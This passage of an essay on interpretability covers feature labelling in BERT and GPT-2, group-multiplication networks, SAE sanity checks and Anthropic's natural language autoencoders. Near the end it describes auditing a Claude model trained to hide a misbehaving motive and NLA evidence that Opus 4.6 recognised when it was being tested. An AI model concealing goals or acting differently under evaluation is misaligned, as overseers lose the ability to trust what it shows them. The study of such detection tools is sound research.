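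They also considered whether a few unusual sentences caused the illusion. On Quora, the most unusual 1% of questions filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and a question about one word in a Dr. Dre song appeared in 56 of the 768 lists. But the illusion remained when they removed the unusual questions.

The readers were another source of error. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets. They had not all read the same sets, so differences between the sentences may explain some of this gap.

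Some directions did have a stable meaning. For each neuron, the researchers sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups, from least to most activating, and checked whether any of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. This happened for 23–30% of neuron–token pairs in a single collection and 1.9% in all four, compared with 1.7% and almost none expected by chance. The tokens that showed this trend for the most neurons included the quotation mark, "can" and "is". A person reading ten sentences about songs is unlikely to notice that "can" is slightly more common than usual, so someone using this method can miss a stable pattern and report an unstable one.

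Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several collections separately, because if the collections were pooled, a neuron's ten most activating examples would usually all come from one of them. When they compared a neuron's top ten examples in two collections, the ranges of activation overlapped only 38% of the time.

Even within one collection, a feature's strongest examples are a narrow sample. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that many features were easier to interpret from their strongest examples than from weaker ones. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes eight features that looked clearly interpretable but did not fire on new text written to activate them, though the way the new text began may have caused three of these failures.

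None of this shows what neuron 221 represents, or whether it has a single meaning. More collections could rule out other labels but would not necessarily suggest the right one.

### Six ways to rearrange three cards

The people who labelled BERT's features saw ten sentences out of hundreds of thousands. Researchers who study networks trained on a small mathematical group can check every possible input, but they have still disagreed about what the network is doing.

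A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rearrangements of a row of cards. Doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement, and working out which one is called multiplying them. Three cards in the order ABC have six rearrangements:

| Order afterwards | Effect on a triangle | Trace | Cards left in place | New slot of card A |
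|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | none | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| CAB | turn by a third | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| BCA | turn by two thirds | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| ACB | flip | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BAC | flip | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| CBA | flip | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A representation (in this mathematical sense) gives every rearrangement a matrix, or square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices matches combining the two rearrangements. If the cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every rearrangement turns the triangle, flips it or leaves it alone, and a 2 × 2 matrix can describe each of these moves. A simpler representation, called the sign, uses −1 for the flips and 1 for the rest. Both are irreducible, meaning they do not split into smaller representations. The trace, which is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, is largest for the rearrangement that changes nothing.

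Cosets divide the rearrangements into equal-sized sets. They are built from a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside the larger one. For example, the two rearrangements that leave card A in the first slot, ABC and ACB, form a subgroup. Following both of them with the same rearrangement gives a coset. This subgroup has three cosets, each containing the two rearrangements that move A to a particular slot. Doing the extra rearrangement first gives different cosets, each containing the two rearrangements that put a particular card in the first slot.

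### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on several groups but focused on S5, the 120 rearrangements of five cards. The network receives two rearrangements and must predict their product, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. It has one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds a number for the first input to a number for the second and replaces a negative total with zero.

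They proposed that the network looks up a matrix for each input and multiplies the two matrices. To score each possible answer, it multiplies that product by the matrix that undoes the answer and takes the trace. The trace is largest for the right answer, because its matrix undoes the product. With three cards, when the right answer is CBA, CBA scores 2, the other two flips score −1 and the remaining three rearrangements score 0.

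The evidence was strong. In their main S5 network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores and nearly all of the variation in the input weights. These were the sign and a four-dimensional version of the triangle representation, called the standard representation. The researchers could also recover the standard matrix of the product almost exactly from the neurons. When they removed the corresponding part of the neurons' activity, the network did worse than random guessing. But this part made up only 11.3% of the variation in the neurons that used the standard representation. Most of the rest depended on only one of the two inputs, and the researchers did not explain in detail how the neurons multiplied the matrices.

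Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. They too noticed at first that the weights were concentrated on particular representations. But when they plotted the neurons' totals before negative values were set to zero, they saw that the first input contributed only a few distinct values to one neuron's total. These values matched the cosets of a subgroup of 20 rearrangements. They then compared every neuron with all 156 subgroups of S5. For S5 and the larger group S6, over 99.2% of neurons were at least partly concentrated on the cosets of some subgroup, most of them almost perfectly.

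With three cards, such a neuron could check whether card A ends up in slot 3 after rearrangement *b* followed by rearrangement *a*. Card A ends up there if *b* moves it to the slot from which *a* fills slot 3.

| Slot | Number for *b* if it moves A here | Number for *a* if it fills slot 3 from here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |

If the slots match, the numbers cancel. If *b* moves A to slot 3 and *a* fills slot 3 from slot 2, the total is 1 and the neuron fires, which rules out every answer with A in slot 3. Negative totals become zero, so those cases need a second neuron with the signs reversed. With enough neurons like these for different cards and slots, only one answer remains.

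On this account, it matters whether a total is zero but not whether it is positive or negative. Stander and colleagues tested this by making negative totals positive instead of replacing them with zero. The network had not been trained this way, but its accuracy stayed at 100% and its error fell. When they swapped the weights for the first and second inputs, accuracy dropped from 99.99% to 1%.

They found no evidence that the neurons multiply matrices, except for the sign, where the matrices are just 1 and −1. They also argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits cosets equally well. In the table of six rearrangements, the trace is always the number of cards left in place minus one, so a network that scores each answer by how many cards it puts in the right slot will rank the answers exactly as if it had calculated traces. The same is true of the standard representation for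 five cards, so we can't tell from the output scores which account is right.

However, the accounts are not equivalent. There are many more subgroups than irreducible representations, and most subgroups involve more than one representation. For one subgroup of ten rearrangements, the weights were concentrated on different representations in different networks. Under the matrix account, these would be different circuits, but Stander and colleagues found that they behaved identically.

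### What both accounts left out

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argued that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account treated the multiplication as a black box. The coset account didn't narrow down the numbers enough. Many sets of numbers cancel when the slots match, but some of them also come close to zero when the slots don't match, and a network with those numbers would make mistakes.

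Wu and colleagues found a pattern that connects the two accounts. Every matrix in the triangle representation moves the three corners onto one another, and a neuron's weights give the position where one corner ends up, measured along a single line. In the card example, 1, 0 and −1 are the positions of the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2, measured along one side from its midpoint. These numbers depend only on which corner a card moves to, so they are constant on cosets. They also come from the matrices of a single representation. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any weights with both properties must have this form.

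They called such a set of points a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation. The standard representation of S5 has five points in four dimensions, and the network needs at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points, or 25 in all. Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled that their networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with four dimensions. The neuron counts explain this, because the other representation needs at least ten points and therefore at least 100 neurons.

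The ρ-set is a small example of a pattern that a network used before researchers had a word for it. Mathematicians can define it in a sentence using existing concepts, so it is not an alien representation in any strong sense. But the earlier teams missed it even though they had the same concepts and similar networks.

### Proofs as a test of an explanation

Wu and colleagues compared explanations by what each one helped them prove about a network's accuracy. Trying all 14,400 inputs gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. With a good explanation, a shorter calculation should be enough to guarantee that most of the network's answers are right.

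Their program first builds an idealized network that works exactly as the explanation describes, and finds how far the right answer's score is ahead of the next highest. Then it calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer is 10 points ahead and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 7, the real network must also be right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which the lead is larger than the most it could be reduced. A bad explanation can make this figure lower than the network's true accuracy, but never higher.

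They tried this on 100 networks trained on S5. Checking every input took an average of 2.20 seconds. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds, because the ideal network is so symmetrical that checking one input is enough. Its guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for the other half, with an average of 50.4%. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network.

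That zero is weaker evidence against cosets than it seems, because the program uses the worst case wherever the coset account doesn't specify something. Wu and colleagues, who wrote the program, acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. A high guarantee is much more informative, because it is hard to get one from an explanation that doesn't fit the weights.

They also questioned the experiments that had seemed to support the coset explanation. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not fit that explanation, the results went in the same direction. An intervention can refute an explanation, but passing the test may be only weak evidence for an explanation if others would pass it too.

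All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had described, so checking for those properties would not have shown that anything was missing. Wu and colleagues examined the networks with low guarantees and found that many departed from the ρ-set pattern. In some, for example, the neurons did not cover every pair of points. A low guarantee can therefore be a sign of something unexplained before anyone can identify it, though it can also come from a loose calculation.

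### What the researchers already knew

Chughtai and colleagues thank Joe Benton and Sam Marks for a conversation that started the project, and for seeing that representation theory was relevant to S5. Marks also contributed the core idea of the algorithm. So the project had the vocabulary of representation theory from the start, and its main measurements were of how much of each layer belonged to each representation. A neuron that was constant on cosets could score very well on this measure without the score revealing the cosets.

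Stander and colleagues found the cosets by looking at raw values, but they also needed expertise in group theory. The subgroup of 20 rearrangements divides S5 into six cosets. Someone without that expertise might have noticed that the neuron had six typical values, but would have had no word for what the inputs sharing each value had in common. Comparing neurons with every subgroup is more thorough than using a list like Broden, because the list of subgroups is complete, but it can still find only patterns that involve subgroups.

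None of these teams gave the same network to people with different training, so the influence of expertise can only be inferred from how the projects went. Expertise also helped researchers correct the earlier accounts. Wu and colleagues began by identifying each neuron's representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had, and then looked for further structure in the matrices. They probably would not have found ρ-sets without knowing about representations.

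### Two descriptions that are partly right

A neuron's weights can both belong to a single representation and be constant on cosets, which Wu and colleagues make precise in a proof. The two descriptions of the weights are therefore compatible, but this does not settle whether the network multiplies matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues claimed and Stander and colleagues denied.

In other networks, the conflict may be real. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several incompatible explanations of one small network could pass the same strict causal tests. They differed in both the algorithm and its location in the network. Choosing the simplest explanation does not always resolve the conflict. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two equally simple explanations that are mirror images of each other.

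Later work on groups still uses both vocabularies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses "approximate cosets" to describe apparently different addition circuits as one general algorithm. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) instead develops a theory of how networks learn irreducible representations of any finite group. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, also describes these networks in terms of representations. It adds that the representations a network uses depend on its random starting values, and that researchers can still identify them only after training.

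## Feature labels written by a language model

The teams that disagreed about matrices and cosets studied networks small enough to inspect one neuron at a time. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to write a label for every one of them and to score the labels.

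### Writing and scoring a label

The explainer model reads the passages on which the neuron or feature fires most strongly, with the activations marked, and writes a short description. The prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tells the explainer to "describe what concept or pattern" the feature detects in one or two sentences, "starting directly with the concept", which assumes that there is a concept to name.

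A second model, the simulator, then reads some passages with the label but without the activations, and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*pᵢ* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² × Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)²)

Here *aᵢ* is the real activation on the *i*-th token, *pᵢ* is the predicted one, and *ā* and *p̄* are their averages. A score of 1 means the real and predicted activations rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

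Suppose a feature fires on words beginning with "coff", and the explainer has labeled it "references to coffee". The numbers are invented:

| Word | Real activation | Prediction from the label |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | 8 | 10 |
| coffeeshop | 8 | 10 |
| garden | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 |
| coffin | 8 | 0 |
| espresso | 0 | 10 |

The label gets a perfect score of 1 on the first four words and 0.33 on all six. It is wrong in both cases, but the score shows this only if the passages happen to include coffins or espresso.

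### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2

Most of GPT-4's labels scored poorly, and people wrote better labels than it did. Atkinson and Feucht reported an average score of 0.147 in one layer. OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, but described most of these neurons as not very interesting. It also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had failed to explain. Scores improved slowly with larger explainer models and fell sharply when the network being labeled was larger.

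OpenAI gave several reasons why a short label might not work. A neuron could be polysemantic, or it could represent "single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for". A low score doesn't show which of these is the cause, and a neuron with an ordinary meaning that GPT-4 missed would also score low. OpenAI also noted that the labels describe only what activates a neuron. A neuron that fires on periods might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

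Bills and colleagues got much higher scores by searching for directions that GPT-4 could explain well instead of using individual neurons. In the layer where neurons averaged 0.147, these directions averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. Because the search keeps the most explainable directions, it is useful for finding features that people have names for, but it will miss a representation that matches no human concept, however much the network relies on it.

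### Testing the most confident labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked a random sample of 300 labels with scores of at least 0.8, which should have been the most trustworthy. They looked for mistakes in both directions. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences, to see whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired, and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fitted the label.

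On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their labels, and only 50% of the words they fired on fit the label. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on "Thursday".

The labels still did far better than labels paired with random neurons, with an average F1 score of 0.56 against zero. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that these labels covered most of a neuron's strongest activations. But a reader who sees the label "days of the week" with a score above 0.8 will probably expect the neuron to fire on the word "Thursday".

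Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score. GPT-4's score used only ten passages for each neuron, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five passages all contain "2000", so the label looks right. The mistake can show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a share *n* of all passages do, the chance of this is

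1 − (1 − *n*)⁵ ≈ 5*n*

If *n* is 0.1%, the chance is about 0.5%, so the label would nearly always get a perfect score even though half of what it covers is wrong.

They also tested whether the labels could locate neurons that the network uses. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons encode the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had given them the relevant label. On most tasks, with the exception of numbers, this worked about as well as choosing neurons at random.

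Choosing neurons whose measured activations tracked the relevant words worked much better, so there were neurons that could change the answer, but GPT-4's labels were a poor guide to them. The labels were only part of the problem, since the researchers found no task on which a single neuron could change the answer alone. A label for one neuron may therefore describe something that has too little effect on its own to matter.

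The labels can also be vague. More than 30% of them contain "related to". If a neuron's label is "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether the neuron should fire on mozzarella or lasagna. Huang and colleagues suggest that labels might be better written in a programming language. For example, a short program could test for the letters "coff", which would make it clear that "coffin" counts as a match.

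### Which labels held up in Llama 3.1

OpenAI labeled neurons, which are often polysemantic, and SAE features were supposed to be easier to name. Ronge and colleagues examined labels that o4-mini, a later OpenAI model, had written for SAE features in Llama 3.1. Several of them held up well:

| Label | What activated the feature | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" | "regret", "grief" and "sorrow", and more weakly "ache" | A cheerful sentence about summer became sorrowful |
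| "instances of the phrase 'would have' or similar expressions" (shortened) | "would have", and more weakly "could have" | Even a plain sentence about photosynthesis turned hypothetical |
| "references to lists and list-making processes" | "checklist", "list" and a note with labeled items | A description of photosynthesis became a labeled list |

The regret feature is the most impressive of these because words such as "grief" and "sorrow" are spelled differently despite their shared meaning. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" also performed well. It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, but not on "ristretto" or "crema".

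The feature that fired on the letters "coff" was one of several with misleading labels. One in layer 18, labeled as concerning the word "Morocco", also fired on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", fired on exposure to loud noise and to new ideas, which fit the label, but also on the exposure of a photograph. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed this feature, a sentence about how photographers change "the exposure of their image" became one about how they change "the way a picture looks".

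They consider whether this feature combines several concepts, whether o4-mini described it badly, or whether the steering went wrong. The simplest explanation seems to be that the feature responds to the word "exposure". O4-mini probably saw passages that used the word in two of its senses and wrote a label that covered both. Like "coff" and "mor", this pattern is easy to describe in English.

The explainer made a different kind of mistake when it labeled a feature "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". The feature fired on words after "cup of" or "drank", including in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself. The explainer had named what people usually drink instead of the preceding words that the feature depended on.

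Labels were also poor at distinguishing features. Three features in different layers were all labeled "references to coffee", but they fired on different parts of the same text and had different effects on the output. Layer 18 alone had five features with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label, such as "Pinot Noir" for the one about wine and coffee, and compared the features' activations. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five lists.

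Some features fired much more strongly on the marker that opens every text than on any word. One of these had the label "phrases related to weight loss and body shaping techniques", and steering it changed the output in a way that fitted the label. The label was partly right, but it left out the strongest activation. Nobody has explained what that activation does, so it is a better candidate for an alien representation than the coffin feature. It may just as well be a side effect of how the SAE was trained.

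The researchers selected these cases and make no claim about how many of Llama's labels are wrong. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests more systematically whether labels hold across languages and scripts. It uses Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so the same sentence can appear in either script with the same meaning. Labels that held in well-represented languages failed in Serbian at up to four times the baseline rate within one language. Failure rates also differed between the two scripts by a factor of up to 1.35, which meaning can't explain. The features themselves often carried over between scripts and languages, but the labels didn't indicate where they would fail.

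### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a label's high score shows that the network learned the feature. (A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all current language models.) They labeled features from networks that had learned nothing, which they made from the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters). In some copies they replaced all the weights with random numbers of a similar size, and in others they used the weights from before training. They trained SAEs on every version and had a Llama model label 100 features from each SAE.

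Their main score took less compute than the simulation score. They showed a model the label and several passages with some tokens highlighted, and asked it in which passages the highlighted tokens were the ones that activate the feature. In the largest Pythia model, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one, but in the smallest model they scored worse.

For comparison, they also fed a trained network new random numbers in place of each token, so the word "coffee" looked different every time it appeared. Labels for that version scored close to chance. The scoring method could therefore detect noise, and the random networks were evidently producing something more regular.

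The likely explanation begins with the text. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, and in the copies with random weights a given token still has the same list every time. Suppose that a few properties *z* describe the token and that the list of numbers is *x* = *Dz*, where *D* is a table of weights that mixes the properties together. If a random layer multiplies the list by *W*, the result is

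*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The mixture has changed but *z* has not, so an SAE can still find those properties. Real layers also do more than simple multiplication. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve this structure and some that random networks strengthen it, but did not determine which effect matters more.

The features differed in a way the scores did not reflect. In the random networks, most of a feature's activation tended to fall on one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers were spread over more tokens, as expected if they represented something more abstract than a word. This matters for alien representations because a label like "the word *nature*" is easy to write and to predict from, so it will score very well. A learned feature that takes a paragraph to describe will score worse, even if it is far more important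 to the network.

The control run by Heap and colleagues shows that a high average score is weak evidence of learning, because the structure of the text can also produce one. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained networks.

### Replies and later controls

Several researchers thought that the result was correct but less alarming than it sounded. The title of one forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, compared the result to a brain-scan study of a dead salmon that cast doubt on much research using such scans. One commenter there suggested that the similar scores came from features that fire on a single token, which a language model can label very easily. Another blamed the evaluation method and was willing to bet that features from random networks would look much worse on inspection.

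Anthropic had tried something similar in 2023 with a one-layer network. The random version had many features for single words, and others the researchers could not interpret, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text. In that experiment, automated scores did separate the trained network from the random one. Those who replied defend SAEs well, but they concede the point about scores.

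Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. GPT-4o-mini wrote labels for 200 features, and a second copy used them to predict which of 100 passages would activate each feature. Half of the passages activated the feature, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions were right 87% of the time for the restricted SAE and 90% for the normal one.

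The restricted SAEs had features broader than single words, such as one labeled "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". The reply about single tokens therefore can't explain this result, though here the language model had been trained and might really represent kindness.

Keeping directions "close to a random starting point" also leaves more room for learning than the phrase suggests. The rule required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so a direction could still have a component of 0.6 at right angles to the starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and training could set where that component pointed in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A stricter version, which fixed at random the weights that determine when each feature fires, did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The scores were therefore sensitive to a severe restriction but barely sensitive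 to a milder one.

In their other experiment, they created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others, and tested four types of SAE on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. If real networks are similar, an SAE could miss most of the rare features even when its reconstructions look good, and an explainer would have no chance to label the missing features.

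Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. Other work has extended the controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same labeling method on many randomized networks to see how often the score is as high as on the real network. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) uses random controls to check whether steering that suppresses features for personal information works better than disturbing the activations in general. *DECODE* (2026) adds that there are no correct labels to compare with, and that different scores can give conflicting results for the same label.

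### Reducing the dependence on the explainer's vocabulary

One fix is to train the explainer on the features' activations. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an ordinary explainer had labeled as third-person singular verbs. Text written to fit that label did not activate the feature. The trained explainer identified it as a feature that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. For another feature, it replaced the label "web development instructions" with a description of one programming language, Dart.

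A trained explainer can describe patterns that have no name of their own, such as "the word 'Hates' in film titles", which nobody would have put on a list of concepts in advance. But it still has to describe them in English. The same would be true of a model trained to explain its own features, even with no second model involved, and of translators that turn a whole set of activations into free text. Training makes the labels more accurate, but it doesn't provide words for something that English can't express briefly.

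Another fix is to look at how a feature affects the network's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found the feature for business competition that produced words about war, gave the explainer a list of the words each feature makes more likely. The list comes from the network's calculations rather than a selection of passages, so it can correct a label that only describes the context in which the feature is usually active. But if a language model then summarizes the list, the final label is again in that model's vocabulary.

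Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, leave out both the passages and the explainer. They calculate two lists from the weights, one of the input tokens that should activate a feature and one of the output tokens it should promote. Leaving aside a normalization step, the output score for a token is

score = *d*₁*u*₁ + *d*₂*u*₂ + …

Here *d* is the direction the feature adds to the activations, and *u* contains the weights the network uses to score that token as the next one. If *d* is (1, 0.5), a token with weights (4, 2) scores 5, and one with weights (1, −2) scores 0. The highest-scoring tokens go on the list.

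In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, one feature's list begins with "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". Another feature promotes versions of "your" in several languages. A third feature's list has "Ex", "ex", "EX", "exh" and "exc", so it clearly concerns spelling. A similar list for the coffin feature would probably have had "coff" near the top, since suppressing the feature removed "coffin" from the output.

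To check that the lists describe real effects, Liu and Deng paired features that had coherent lists with comparable features that didn't. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and the model, switching off the feature with the coherent list changed the score of its top token more than switching off the other feature did.

Only about a quarter of Gemma's features had coherent output lists. That share depends on where Liu and Deng set their cutoffs, and one of their three measures gives higher scores to lists whose tokens are spelled alike, which they describe as "what humans expect" of a meaningful feature. In Llama 3.1, almost no features in the first layers had coherent output lists, but more than half of those in the last layer did. The input lists showed the opposite trend, so anyone who read only the output lists would have missed most of the meaningful features in the early layers.

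For the remaining features, Liu and Deng suggest looking at attention, which lets a network draw on information from other positions in the text. The weights show whether an active feature changes which earlier positions the next layer draws on, or how much later positions draw on this one. A feature can have a precise effect on attention even if it matches no recognizable word, and that effect could be described without relying on the explainer's vocabulary. The description would cover only where the information goes, not what it is about.

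## An activation translator trained on false descriptions

Liu and Deng's lists and the labels an explainer model writes both describe one feature at a time. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that skips features and turns all of a layer's activations for one token into a few paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call it a natural language autoencoder (NLA) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They had no correct descriptions to train on, so they rewarded descriptions from which a second model could rebuild the activations. A false description can pass this test. In a later experiment, an NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as usual even though a judge found 99.3% of its claims implausible.

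### From activations to text and back

An NLA consists of two models, both made from copies of the network under study. The verbalizer receives the activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of them. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones:

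*L* = average of ‖*h* − *AR*(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the original activations, *z* is the verbalizer's description, and *AR*(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

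FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

The denominator is the error from always guessing *h̄*, the average activation. If that error is 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

### Claude's summaries and the penalty

When both models started as plain copies of the network, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received activations in place of a word. In some early runs the text became garbled even though the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added an initial training stage. They cut passages off at random points, recorded the activations at the last token and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the truncated text. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This stage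 alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed Claude the passage but not the activations. They asked it which features a language model would use to predict the next words, and what the model must be "thinking about". They admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. Claude's summaries also use short paragraphs and bold headings, and this style persists through the rest of the training.

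A penalty helps to preserve it. For each token the verbalizer writes, the penalty compares its current probabilities *p* with the probabilities *q* it had after the starting stage:

KL = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Suppose the verbalizer first gave "Russian" and "Spanish" a probability of 50% each. Changing this to 90% and 10% adds a penalty of 0.37. Giving 90% to a garbled token that started at 0.1% adds about 5.9, which only a much better reconstruction would offset. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that the starting stage and the penalty keep the text in fluent English, which accurate reconstruction does not require. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If the starting summaries were false, it would discourage the verbalizer from moving away from them.

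### Rhymes, Russian and hidden motives

The best evidence for NLAs comes from cases where researchers could check the descriptions another way. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", usually ending the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

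Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the steering may only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus's instructions rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one, and Opus nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference between the two versions, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. They took this as evidence that the description had captured what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering might work like telling the model in a prompt that even numbers are penalized. The internal state could then be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

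The most convincing case involved a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the NLA's text mentioned the eventual language long before the model switched to it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated prompts into English for training but left the answers untranslated. They looked for such data and found it. This discovery was an independent check on the NLA's text, because the faulty data existed whether or not the text was accurate.

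Anthropic also used NLAs in safety audits. In one exercise, an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive of a Claude model that researchers trained to misbehave. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so some of the answer may have come from the verbalizer's weights instead of the activations it was describing.

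In other audits, the NLA's text suggested that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate also tended to fall when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that an internal state that tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. "Aware of being tested" may be only the closest human description of what the network represents.

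### Good themes and invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false statements in the NLA's text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. When they had another Claude model check the claims against the passages, claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or details. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who studied NLAs later, report that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% for named things and 24% for details.

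True claims were more likely than false ones to appear in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens. Deleting a true claim also made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, though the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes, especially repeated ones, and confirming anything important by another method.

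Deleting a false claim related to the passage hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated false claim, so some false claims evidently helped the reconstructor. This fits less well with the idea that reconstruction rewards truth. The share of false claims also stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

### The Carthage experiments

In July 2026, Zhang and Turner investigated whether training corrects bad starting descriptions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found NLAs with different starting descriptions rebuilt activations about equally well, although their text differed in plausibility.

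Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the descriptions Claude wrote for the starting stage. In the first experiment, they added the same sentence to every description: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but it disappeared from all its descriptions within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about 12% of that stage.

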